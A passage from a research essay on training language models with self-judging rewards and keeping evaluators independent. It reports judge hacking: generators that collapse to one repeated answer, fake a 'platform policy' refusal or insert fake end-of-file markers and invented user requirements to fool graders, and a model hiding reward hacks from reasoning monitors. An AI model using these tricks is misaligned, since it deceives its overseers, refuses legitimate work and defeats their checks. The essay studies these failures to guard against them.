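This worked surprisingly well at first, roughly doubling accuracy on held-out competition problems. With two of the three training sets, accuracy peaked at about the same level as in runs that used the true answers. With the third and largest, DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level that runs with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless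 of the problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always agree, so it earns the full reward. Training for more than two passes over one of the other sets also ended in collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives the usual explanation for a single question, which is that rewarding the majority pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If that answer is wrong, training entrenches the error. But this makes the early success hard to explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that the explanation must consider the whole batch of questions. All the questions update the same weights, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's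 answers to it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 questions, but they estimate that the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those 76.

The reason is that updates from correct labels partly share a direction, so their sum over $B$ questions grows in proportion to $B$, while updates from wrong majority answers point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$. Wilson and colleagues also flipped correct labels at random. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times its size but keeps its direction. In their measurements, the direction held with up to 30% of labels flipped. Flipping the same share by a single rule that targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones destroyed it.

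Majority voting can still fail over a long run, and training on true answers still ended with better results. Wilson and colleagues expect failure where a misconception is widespread or where training revisits the same questions until their errors accumulate. The second case fits what Shafayat and colleagues saw after repeated passes. Their batches also had only 16 questions each, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal only starts to dominate at about 50 questions, though they measured this on a different model.

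The pattern of a judge's mistakes matters more than their number. Random errors slow training down, but Zhou's judge consistently favored short, tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and such errors don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards with a general preference, including those from a learned reward model, fell measurably short of the true direction.

### Six conditions

Theory and experiment together suggest six conditions for sharing weights. Each experiment tests only one or two of them, so the list is a judgement about what the evidence supports.

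| Condition | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Training never rewards a verdict for being high, only for matching outside labels | Experiment |
| Outside labels keep correcting the judge as the generator changes | Experiment that labels help; argument about how often |
| The judge brings something the generator lacked, such as its own solution, a tool, more reasoning or a rubric | Experiment, mostly in maths |
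| The judge stays frozen, or developers save each version, so that they can measure drift | Mostly argument |
| The judge's score is a small part of a reward that checkable outcomes dominate | One experiment, plus argument |
| A final evaluator exists outside the loop | Argument, supported by runs that collapsed |

### What the judge learns from

Africa and Ting's experiments are the reason for never rewarding a high verdict in itself. One can instead give the judging text no reward, or reward it for being right. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) rewarded it for being right in *S2J*, after noticing that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the worse of two answers on 37% of the problems it had solved correctly by itself.

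In their method, Solve-to-Judge, the model sees a question and two candidate answers, writes its own solution, and then picks the better candidate. It earns 0.5 if its solution is correct and 0.5 if its verdict matches a known label. For tasks without a correct answer, such as creative writing, a separate reward model helps to score the solution. Sun and colleagues tested each part of the reward alone:

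| What training rewarded | Correct verdicts on checkable tasks | Wrong verdicts on problems it could solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Its own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Its verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Training the model to solve problems made it a worse judge unless outside labels also corrected its verdicts. In *URPO*, judging likewise stayed weak without preference data. Sun and colleagues call their method self-evolving because it doesn't rely on distillation (training a model to imitate a more powerful one). But it did rely on known answers, human preferences and another model's scores, and a larger Qwen model wrote some of the candidate answers in the training data. They also never used the finished judge to train a generator, so the experiment shows how to make a shared model judge better, but not that its judgments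 would stay reliable if a generator was trained to score well with it.

How often the judge needs correcting is an open question. DeepSeek corrected its judge in rounds for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, while Moonshot AI corrects its judge continually. Rentschler and Roberts needed correct answers in only a small share of the judge's prompts, but one result on easy maths problems doesn't establish a general rule.

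### What the judge has that the generator lacked

Making the judge commit to its own answer is the best-tested way to give it something extra, and in Zhou's maths experiments this removed nearly all false positives. *EvoLM* instead gives the judge a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria for the question. Its main version has two sets of weights. One Qwen3-8B model writes the answers and, in a separate call, the rubric. A frozen Qwen3-1.7B model scores the answers against the rubric. Training alternates every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics.

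A rubric earns reward if it makes the small judge score a better answer above a worse one. Raising both scores equally earns no reward, so the rubric writer has no incentive to inflate grades. Over training, the rubrics became more concrete. For a maths question, the rubric came to state the expected result, such as a maximum area of 144, so the judge only had to compare each answer with it. The rubric writer sees only the question, so a candidate answer can't anchor it. This is close to commit-first judging and must have the same weakness, since a model that gets the problem wrong will put the wrong answer into the rubric.

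When the trained generator shared weights with the rubric writer, it averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks. Using separate models gave the same average but took twice the memory. Generators trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5%, and those trained with rubrics from GPT-4.1 averaged 66.7%. This is one of the few direct tests of sharing weights, but it only tests sharing between the generator and the rubric writer. Whether or not they shared weights, a separate, frozen model gave the scores.

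*EvoLM* uses no outside labels. Its main version treats the answer the generator wrote later in training as the better one, so if the generator got worse, the rubric writer would learn to prefer worse answers. The benchmark results show that this didn't happen over 500 steps, but nothing in the training loop would have prevented it.

### Frozen, live and versioned judges

Freezing the judge does not by itself prevent hacking. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. With three of the four judging prompts they tried, the generator learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20%, as it did when a program checked the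 arithmetic.

That fourth prompt is a success for sharing weights, but it depended on an outside check. The researchers revised the prompt to reduce false positives, which they measured with a program that checked whether each solution was right. Someone working on a task without such a program couldn't have told the good prompt from the three bad ones.

In a second experiment, the same base model wrote integration practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose by 8 points to 43%. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference means very little. Progress then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues blame the frozen judge and suggest updating it together with the generator, but they didn't test this.

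*EvoLM* comes closest to such a test. It compares a rubric writer that kept learning alongside the generator with one that trained first and then stayed frozen. The version that kept learning scored 69.3%, against 68.3% for the frozen one. But the two versions also obtained their example pairs differently, because comparing later answers with earlier ones requires a generator that changes. When both versions used the same source of pairs, the advantage was 0.6 points in one case and 0.3 in the other. Other design choices changed the average by more than that. Together with Stranges and Yang's inconclusive comparison of moving and fixed judges, these results suggest that the choice matters less for performance than one might expect, at least in short runs.

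Old checkpoints can be useful in another way. In the standard self-rewarding loop, the current model writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, and as it improves, the two become harder to tell apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the difference in quality, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over the course of training. They prove that the DPO update vanishes as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge. Their remedy takes the two answers from different points in time:

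1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them.
2. The best answer from the current model becomes the preferred one. The worst answer overall, which tends to come from the initial model, becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of them above the preferred answer, it takes that place.
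4. The current model trains on the improved pairs.

With about the same amount of computing, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for the standard loop. The experiment shows that a live judge can run short of useful contrasts, and that saved versions of the generator can supply them. It doesn't compare live and frozen judges, because the current model was the judge in both cases.

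The main reason to freeze or save the judge is therefore measurement. If the acceptance rate rises while the generator and judge are both changing, either the answers have improved, or they have become more persuasive, or the judge has become more lenient. Zhou could rule out a more lenient judge because the original judge was still available to score old and new answers side by side. Developers can run the same test with a judge that keeps changing if they save its weights at regular intervals and have every saved version score one fixed set of answers.

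### How much of the reward comes from the judge

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StraTA*, used a live judge in a minor role. They trained Qwen2.5 models as agents on tasks such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. The agent writes a short strategy, acts on it, and then reviews its own run, flagging steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each flagged step receives a small penalty. The main reward comes from the simulated environment, which gives up to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent gets no reward for the text it writes when judging.

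The researchers tested penalties of different sizes on a 3-billion-parameter model. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Penalty per flagged step | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

On WebShop, self-judgment helped considerably at low weight but did slightly worse than no judgment when the penalty was 1. At that size, a flagged step in a successful run can earn no more than a step in a failed one. On ALFWorld, the results varied without a clear pattern, and the differences are probably mostly noise.

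A low weight doesn't always limit the judge's influence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. If four attempts all fail and the judge subtracts 0.1 from one of them, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, which gives advantages of about +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. A penalty of 1 or 0.01 would give the same advantages. Whenever the checkable outcome is the same for the whole group, the advantages depend only on the judge's penalties, which may be why penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 worked equally well on WebShop. Some versions of GRPO subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small penalty produces only small advantages.

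Xue and colleagues checked the self-judgments against those of GPT-5.5, which took no part in training. The two agreed on 72.6% of steps at the start and 90.1% after 50 training steps. The judge may have improved, but the runs it reviewed had also changed. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about 62% of steps at the start and about 31% later, so the later runs were cleaner and perhaps easier to assess. GPT-5.5 also looked for signs that the agent only pretended to follow its strategy. It found suspicious behaviour in 1.5% of 200 ALFWorld runs and 3% of 200 WebShop runs, but confirmed no cases. An audit by one model can miss cases, but the environment also measured success directly, which is stronger evidence.

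No experiment directly tests the last condition, a final evaluator outside the loop. The argument for it comes from the runs that went wrong while the judge's own scores kept looking good. Shafayat and colleagues needed known answers to find the stopping point, and Simonds and colleagues needed a checking program to find the prompt that worked.

### A maths tutor and an essay writer

Suppose a company trains a model to write worked solutions to school maths problems and wants the same model to judge how clear they are. A program compares the final answer with a key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A frozen copy of the starting model then adds at most 0.1 for clarity.

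Most of the conditions are easy to meet here. The company can keep the clarity score out of the text that training rewards. Teachers can grade a sample of explanations every few weeks to check the judge and, if necessary, train a new version. The judge can solve the problem before reading the explanation, and hidden exam problems can serve as the final evaluation. Because the clarity bonus never exceeds 0.1, a wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a correct one, however persuasive it is.

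A risk remains in groups where every answer is correct. If the tutor gets 85% of problems right and writes eight solutions to each, all eight will be correct at least $0.85^8 \approx 27\%$ of the time, and more often if some problems are much easier than others. In those groups only the clarity score separates the answers, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the differences. The company should leave out that division or skip those groups. The judge could still come to reward explanations that sound clear but teach badly. However, correctness is checked separately, and the teachers' grades would probably reveal the problem, so sharing weights is tolerable.

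Suppose the company trains an essay writer in the same way, using only the model's own scores as the reward, with no graded essays or outside readers. It can still freeze the judge and keep the grades out of the rewarded text. It can also ask the judge for a rubric, as in *EvoLM*, but the rubric would come from the model whose taste is in question. Having the judge write its own essay first helps little, because two good essays needn't resemble each other. If the scores rise, the company has nothing to check them against, so it can't tell whether the essays have improved or just become longer and more insistent, like the arguments in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' experiment.

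Such a loop won't necessarily fail. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model probably did improve on open-ended instructions, but it started from human rankings, and blind human votes confirmed the result. A model trained to write essays without such human judgments might do equally well, but its developers wouldn't know. They could find out by paying readers to grade a sample of essays in each round, though not by replacing the judge with an unrelated model.

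### Could the judge outgrow its anchor?

The most serious objection to these conditions is that they hold a changing model to a fixed standard. As the generator improves, subtler faults replace its old ones, and fixed criteria may no longer separate good answers from bad. Eventually the model may do work that its human graders can't assess. *EvoLM* makes this argument and supports it with a comparison in which a fixed reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 produced the weakest generator. That generator scored 59.7%, almost 10 points below the one whose rubrics changed along with it.

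The figure is weaker evidence for a changing judge than it seems. The untrained Qwen3-8B that produced rubrics was also fixed, and generators trained with those rubrics reached 67.5%, so being fixed can explain only a small part of what was wrong with the reward model. The ranking of all these generators also comes from fixed benchmarks, most of them with known answers, so the case for a changing judge still depends on fixed evaluation.

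*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the generator and judge can work together. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and improves its harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. After each round, the system looks for recurring faults in the agent's runs and turns them into new criteria. A judge checks each run against the criteria without knowing whether the run succeeded. Criteria that separate failed runs from successful ones gain priority, and those whose faults no longer occur become dormant. The criteria therefore change as the agent changes.

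They don't decide whether a change is an improvement, however. The system accepts a new harness only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than a set margin. On a third set of tasks, used for the final result, the method averaged 53.7% with one model and 38.0% with another, against 49.2% and 32.7% for the best competing methods. Training weights may be harder to control than editing a harness, but the same division is possible. The judge can change as often as is useful, provided that the test of whether the change helped stays fixed.

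The objection still has some force where no such check exists. If an improved judge and an old answer key disagree, either may be wrong, and the judge's confidence can't settle which. New evidence from outside the loop, such as a proof checker's result, an experiment or the verdict of a better-informed group of experts, can sometimes settle it. An anchor that has become too easy needs a harder replacement, also from outside the loop. For work that no outside check can assess, a judge that has outgrown its anchor looks the same as one that has drifted from the truth.

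## Why must the final evaluator stay outside the training loop?

A judge that changes with the generator needs a fixed check, which the final evaluator is supposed to provide. The evaluator's verdicts never update the weights directly, but it can still lose its independence from training. If it is related to a model that shaped the training, it may favor the generator's outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. If the generator has learned to exploit flaws in its judge, the same exploits may work on the evaluator. Developers can also let the evaluator's verdicts influence the model by consulting it repeatedly during development.

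### When the evaluator is a relative

Li and colleagues define preference leakage as the inflation of evaluation scores that occurs when the evaluator is related to the model that produced the training data. A student model trained on a teacher model's example answers picks up the teacher's tone and layout along with its knowledge. An evaluator related to the teacher tends to favor the same tone and layout, so it scores the student higher than an equally skilled but unrelated evaluator would.

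Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as teachers and as evaluators. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two students, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. The students started from pre-trained weights without instruction training, so that they wouldn't already have another model's habits. The evaluators then compared the students in pairs on 500 questions from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0.

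Let $W_{i,j}$ be the share of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when model $j$ is the evaluator, and let $\bar{W}_i$ be the average of $W_{i,i}$ and $W_{i,j}$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{j,j} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

If two students are equally good but each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins, the score is 20%.

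| Teachers and evaluators | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score measures disagreement between two evaluators, so it would be near zero even if both had the same bias. The near-zero score in the last row therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are fair evaluators.

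Li and colleagues varied the kind of relation for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to find out which kind matters most. In the inheritance condition, answers from a student of GPT-4o trained a fresh Mistral model, which GPT-4o then evaluated. The Gemini side worked the same way. In the family conditions, a sibling of the teacher evaluated the student.

| Relation between teacher and evaluator | Leakage score |
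|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, close sibling (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Being the same model mattered most, but inheritance mattered almost as much, so a preference can survive being passed through an intermediate model. Belonging to the same model family mattered much less. The family figures may be a little low because the older evaluators were also weaker, and an evaluator that makes more random mistakes shows less of any preference. This ranking is awkward for developers because they often can't find out whose outputs a model learned from, which matters more than the brand they can easily see.

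In a self-judging pipeline, the judge usually contributes verdicts, not example answers. Li and colleagues tested a setup close to this. They first fine-tuned the students on human-written text, then had each teacher choose between pairs of answers and trained the students on those choices with DPO. Each teacher served as both training-time judge and final evaluator. The leakage score was 5.2%, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons between equally good students, and far below the 23.6% from learning the teacher's own text. But this was one round of training on a fixed set of answers, and a generator that trains against its judge for hundreds of steps has many more chances to learn which answers the judge scores highly.

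The leakage grew steadily with the teacher's share of the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It was smallest on maths questions and larger on writing and programming. Style explains a good part of it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, leakage between the GPT and Gemini evaluators fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The evaluators favoured their own students but didn't seem to recognise their answers. Asked whether a student had written a given answer, they did about as well as guessing, although a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Hiding authorship, a sensible precaution against self-preference, therefore won't stop leakage. Li and colleagues also tested several corrections with GPT-4 as the evaluator, using answers that people had compared, some of them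 from models trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students than their rivals. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this figure (it went from 17.8 to 18.3), while adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3 but didn't eliminate the bias.

### When the same trick fools both

Choosing a strong evaluator unrelated to the generator, to avoid preference leakage, can still fail, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tests whether a judge that reasons before scoring trains a better generator than one that scores immediately, on tasks where no program can check the answer.

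In their design, one strong model stands in for the truth. This "gold" judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The experiment went as follows:

1. The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a number immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then practised with GRPO, earning $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$ for a predicted score $\hat{s}$ when the gold score was $s$.
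3. Three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) trained on the smaller judges' scores, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold judge scored the generators' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. These scores never went into the generators' training.

Generators trained with non-reasoning judges showed ordinary judge hacking. Their scores from the training judge rose towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from the gold judge first rose and then dropped. Larger training judges delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold judge didn't prevent it either, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model failed at all four strengths tried.

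With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for most of the run, then sharply somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. Anyone who looked only at these curves would have concluded that reasoning judges solve judge hacking.

One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change to succeed. The Llama generator, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, refused, citing a "platform policy" that forbade it to write text. It added a line marking the end of the response and a note praising the refusal as correct. Then it made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and advice on habits, and said several times that the request violated it. In its reasoning, the gold judge called the refusal appropriate and found nothing adversarial, and it gave the answer a 9. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100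 of the generator's outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

Liu and colleagues had seen answers crafted to win a high score in early tests, so the judging prompt already included a rule against them. They rewrote the prompt to target this particular trick, but the gold judge still missed it.

The gold judge wasn't really outside the loop. It never trained a generator directly, but the smaller judges had learned its scores and its way of reasoning, which is a case of inheritance. A generator that learns to fool a close imitation of the gold judge is also practising how to fool the gold judge itself. An ablation supports this. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold judge's written reasoning, the generators fooled only those judges, and the gold judge's scores fell as usual. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well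 without the imitation stage as with it (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), so the important difference was probably in how the judges reasoned.

The objection doesn't apply to Liu and colleagues' next test. They entered the same Llama generator in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed rival model. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was much stronger than both the 8-billion-parameter generator and the 4-billion-parameter judge. It also saw different prompts and compared answers, whereas the training judge gave scores. On 250 creative writing prompts, the generator won 89.6% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) but behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

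On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, mostly about software and maths, the score was a more plausible 39.1%. But a second Llama generator, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2% on those prompts and 90.8% on creative writing. Its answers contained fake end-of-file markers and extra requirements, written as if they came from the user, which the answers then met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as real and mark the rival answer down for ignoring them.

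Arena-Hard's instructions for the hard prompts tell the evaluator to write its own answer before judging. Zhou's commit-first judging is similar and removed nearly all the errors in maths. Here there was no single correct answer to match, so the evaluator still had to decide which of two answers served the user better, and the generator had distorted the evaluator's idea of what the user wanted.

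Only the Llama generators did so well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the generators that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B to the difference in starting model. The evaluator, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and a current one might well detect an invented policy. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as the gold judge, so the two may share a weakness for appeals to policy. Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard evaluator, would have been a better test because it comes from a different company, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

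I would not put much weight on the particular trick, then.

Being separate and stronger didn't protect the evaluator. Its scores didn't reveal the problem, but reading a handful of answers did.

### When developers choose by the final score

The evaluator's verdicts can also influence the model through developers' choices. If developers run the final evaluation on 50 saved versions of a generator and release the highest scorer, the scores determine which weights are released, even though training never used those scores. The same happens when developers choose a judging prompt or rubric because it raised the final score. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 in this way to decide when to stop training, and Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of known answers for the same purpose. Both practices are reasonable, but data used this way become development data, and the final evaluation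 needs different data.

A test set is only a sample of all possible questions, so every score contains some luck. If each new choice depends on earlier scores, the choices gradually fit that particular sample. Statisticians call the resulting error adaptive overfitting.

A developer who can only guess can still score well above 50% on a test of 400 yes-or-no questions by submitting many answer sheets and using the scores. A sheet of random answers scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best of 101 random sheets will score about 56%. The developer can do better by reversing all the answers on every sheet that scores below 50%, which raises the average score to about 52%, and then taking the majority answer across all 101 sheets for each question. The combined sheet scores about 66%, but the developer would still get only about half of any new questions right.

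Picking the best of $k$ fixed candidates on a test of $n$ questions inflates the winner's score by an amount that grows slowly with $k$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. When each choice builds on earlier scores, the inflation can grow much faster, as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a way to get more use out of one test set. The developer has a development set and can look at it freely. A program keeps the holdout set, which the developer never sees, and answers questions about it under a simple rule:

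1. The developer submits a version of the model, and the program computes its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, the program reports only the development score.
3. If they differ by more, the program reports the holdout score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the holdout set needs replacing.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a version scores 64% on the development set and 63% on the holdout, the method reports 64%, and the developer learns only that the development score can be trusted. If a version scores 72% and 62%, the method reports about 62%, and the developer learns that the improvement was mostly luck. (The full method also adds noise to the threshold.) Because no reported score depends much on any single holdout question, the developer can't work out the holdout's quirks as in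 the example with random sheets. The method can be used for a great many checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

How much this matters in practice is less certain. Versions saved during one training run mostly give the same answers, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among random answer sheets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the image recognition benchmark after years of heavy reuse. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that did better on the old test still did better on the new one, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse. However, those models were scored against an answer key, so the result may not carry over to pipelines in which a model judges the answers.

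Reusing a language model as evaluator carries a further risk that a protected holdout can't remove. Dwork and colleagues' method guards against overfitting to chance features of a particular set of questions, but a weakness in the evaluator will be there on every new question too. If developers keep choosing the prompts and checkpoints that GPT-4.1 scores highest, they may select for whatever it overrates, and its grades on fresh questions will confirm the choice. A different kind of grader therefore has to grade the same answers from time to time.

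### Training that reached the evidence

Google has examined a case in which training affected the evidence an evaluator would rely on. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, such as a plan to pass the tests without solving the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training also puts pressure on the reasoning. The estimate comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

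Over the run, the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so measuring honesty by counting those words would have shown a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. Direct pressure on the reasoning therefore probably made the model stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

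The model's reasoning had been useful evidence because nothing rewarded the model for how that reasoning looked. Once training put pressure on the reasoning, the model could respond by hacking less or by mentioning its hacks less, and it did the latter. Google could still detect the hacking because it also checked the solutions themselves, where a change in wording couldn't hide it. An evaluation that relied on the reasoning alone would have been wrong without anyone noticing.

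### May the evaluator ever share weights?

The final evaluator may share the generator's weights if something other than the model's opinion determines the verdict. On a maths test with a hidden answer key, the grader only has to find the final answer in the generator's working and decide whether it matches the key, for example whether "three quarters" matches 0.75. A grader with the generator's weights may share all the generator's misconceptions about maths, but it doesn't need to solve the problem. Similarly, if hidden tests decide whether a program works, a model with the generator's weights can read the test log and report the result without harming the evaluation.

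The grader's verdict has to depend on the answer key, however, and a weak model may not follow the key. In Han and colleagues' experiment on solar cells, Qwen3-14B still accepted about a tenth of its own wrong answers when it was given the key. A shared grader is tolerable when people have checked a sample of its verdicts and found few mistakes. It should also receive as little of the generator's output as possible. If a program extracts the final answer and passes on nothing else from that output, the generator can't include a note to the grader of the kind that Liu and colleagues found.

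The tests must also come from outside. A model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in each, so the program can pass and appear correct when it is wrong. A rubric written by the same model has the same problem, because it also depends on that model's view of the task.

When there is no answer key and the model picks the better answer itself, the final evaluation is weak if the evaluator shares weights with the training-time judge. The two are as closely related as models can be, any trick that works on the judge also works on the evaluator, and training has in effect already consulted the evaluator thousands of times. Its scores can help find bugs during development, but they can't support a claim that the model has improved.

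Developers do grade new models with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used its own verifier to compare DeepSeekMath-V2 with rival models. Google's safety report has separate sections on independent external testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Outside testers add a different kind of independence because they have less reason to want a good result. But they can also use a grader related to the model being tested, so it helps to ask both who ran a test and what decided each verdict.

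### What independence costs

The table ranks common evaluators from most to least independent of training. The order is a judgement and assumes that the developers haven't already used the evaluation to make choices.

| Final evaluator | What decides the verdict | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a hidden key or hidden tests | The key or the tests | Gaps in the tests, odd answer formats | High to prepare, almost nothing per answer |
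| Any model that only matches answers to a hidden key | The key | Matching errors, notes to the grader | Same, plus a small cost per answer |
| Experts who don't know which model wrote what | Expert judgement | Persuasive writing, small samples | Highest per answer |
| Unrelated model without a key | The model's preference | Shared blind spots, tricks that carry over | Low |
| Relative of the judge or generator, without a key | The model's preference | The same, plus preference leakage | Low |
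| The training-time judge itself, without a key | The preference that training rewarded | All of these, with judge hacking built in | Lowest |

Answer keys and tests rank above experts because writing style doesn't affect their results, but they only work for tasks with checkable answers. For an essay or a research plan, experts are the best evaluators available, though they can still be fooled, particularly by a generator trained on human approval.

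Cost is the usual reason for going down the table, and a mixed arrangement can reduce it. A model grades every answer, people grade a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the model's average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model's average on all answers} + \text{average of (human grade} - \text{model grade) on the sample}$$

Suppose a model accepts 90% of 10,000 essays, and readers grade 400 of them. Among those 400, the readers reject 30% that the model accepted and accept 1% that it rejected, a net difference of 29 points. Subtracting this from the model's 90% gives an estimated acceptance rate of 61%, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points. The readers' 400 grades alone would have given a margin of 4.8 points, so adding the model's 10,000 grades barely reduced it. If the model and the readers had disagreed on only 4% of the essays, equally often in each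 direction, the margin would have been about 2 points. Readers alone would have to grade about 2,300 essays to get the same margin.

A model evaluator saves money only to the extent that it already agrees with people, and training the generator against a similar judge tends to destroy that agreement. Developers therefore have to remeasure the correction for each new version of the generator, as they do a judge's error rates.

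## Which records must be kept apart?

When a generator and a judge share weights, nothing inside the model separates the two roles. An auditor therefore has to check that they stayed distinct by looking at what text each call received, where its output went, and which files the program that made the call could open.

Access rules must therefore apply to programs, not to weights. A company can run one checkpoint twice, under a generator account and a judge account, and give each account its own folders. A model without tools can read only its prompt, but one that can run commands can read everything its account can open, which may be far more than its developers intended.

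### Seven records and who may open them

The list below draws on published advice about evaluation and on documented failures in working systems. No standard prescribes it. "Trainer" means the program that updates the weights. An auditor may read all the records.

| Record | What it contains | Who may write it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt splits | Separate lists of questions for training, judge calibration and final evaluation | Someone outside the training team, once, before training | Each role, but only its own list |
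| Candidates | Every answer written in training, with the generator's checkpoint and sampling settings | Generator | Judge, trainer |
| Training verdicts | Every score and the judge's full text, with its checkpoint, prompt, rubric and sampling settings | Judge | Trainer |
| Outside labels | Human grades or known answers that measure or correct the judge, each with its source | The people or programs that supply them | Whoever calibrates or trains the judge |
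| Hidden answer key | Correct answers or tests for the final questions | Whoever built the final test | Final evaluator |
| Final verdicts | The generator's answers to the final questions and the grade for each | Final evaluator | Nobody in training; developers get the overall score |
| Decision log | Every choice made after someone saw a final score | Developers, who can add entries but not delete them | Anyone who relies on the final score |

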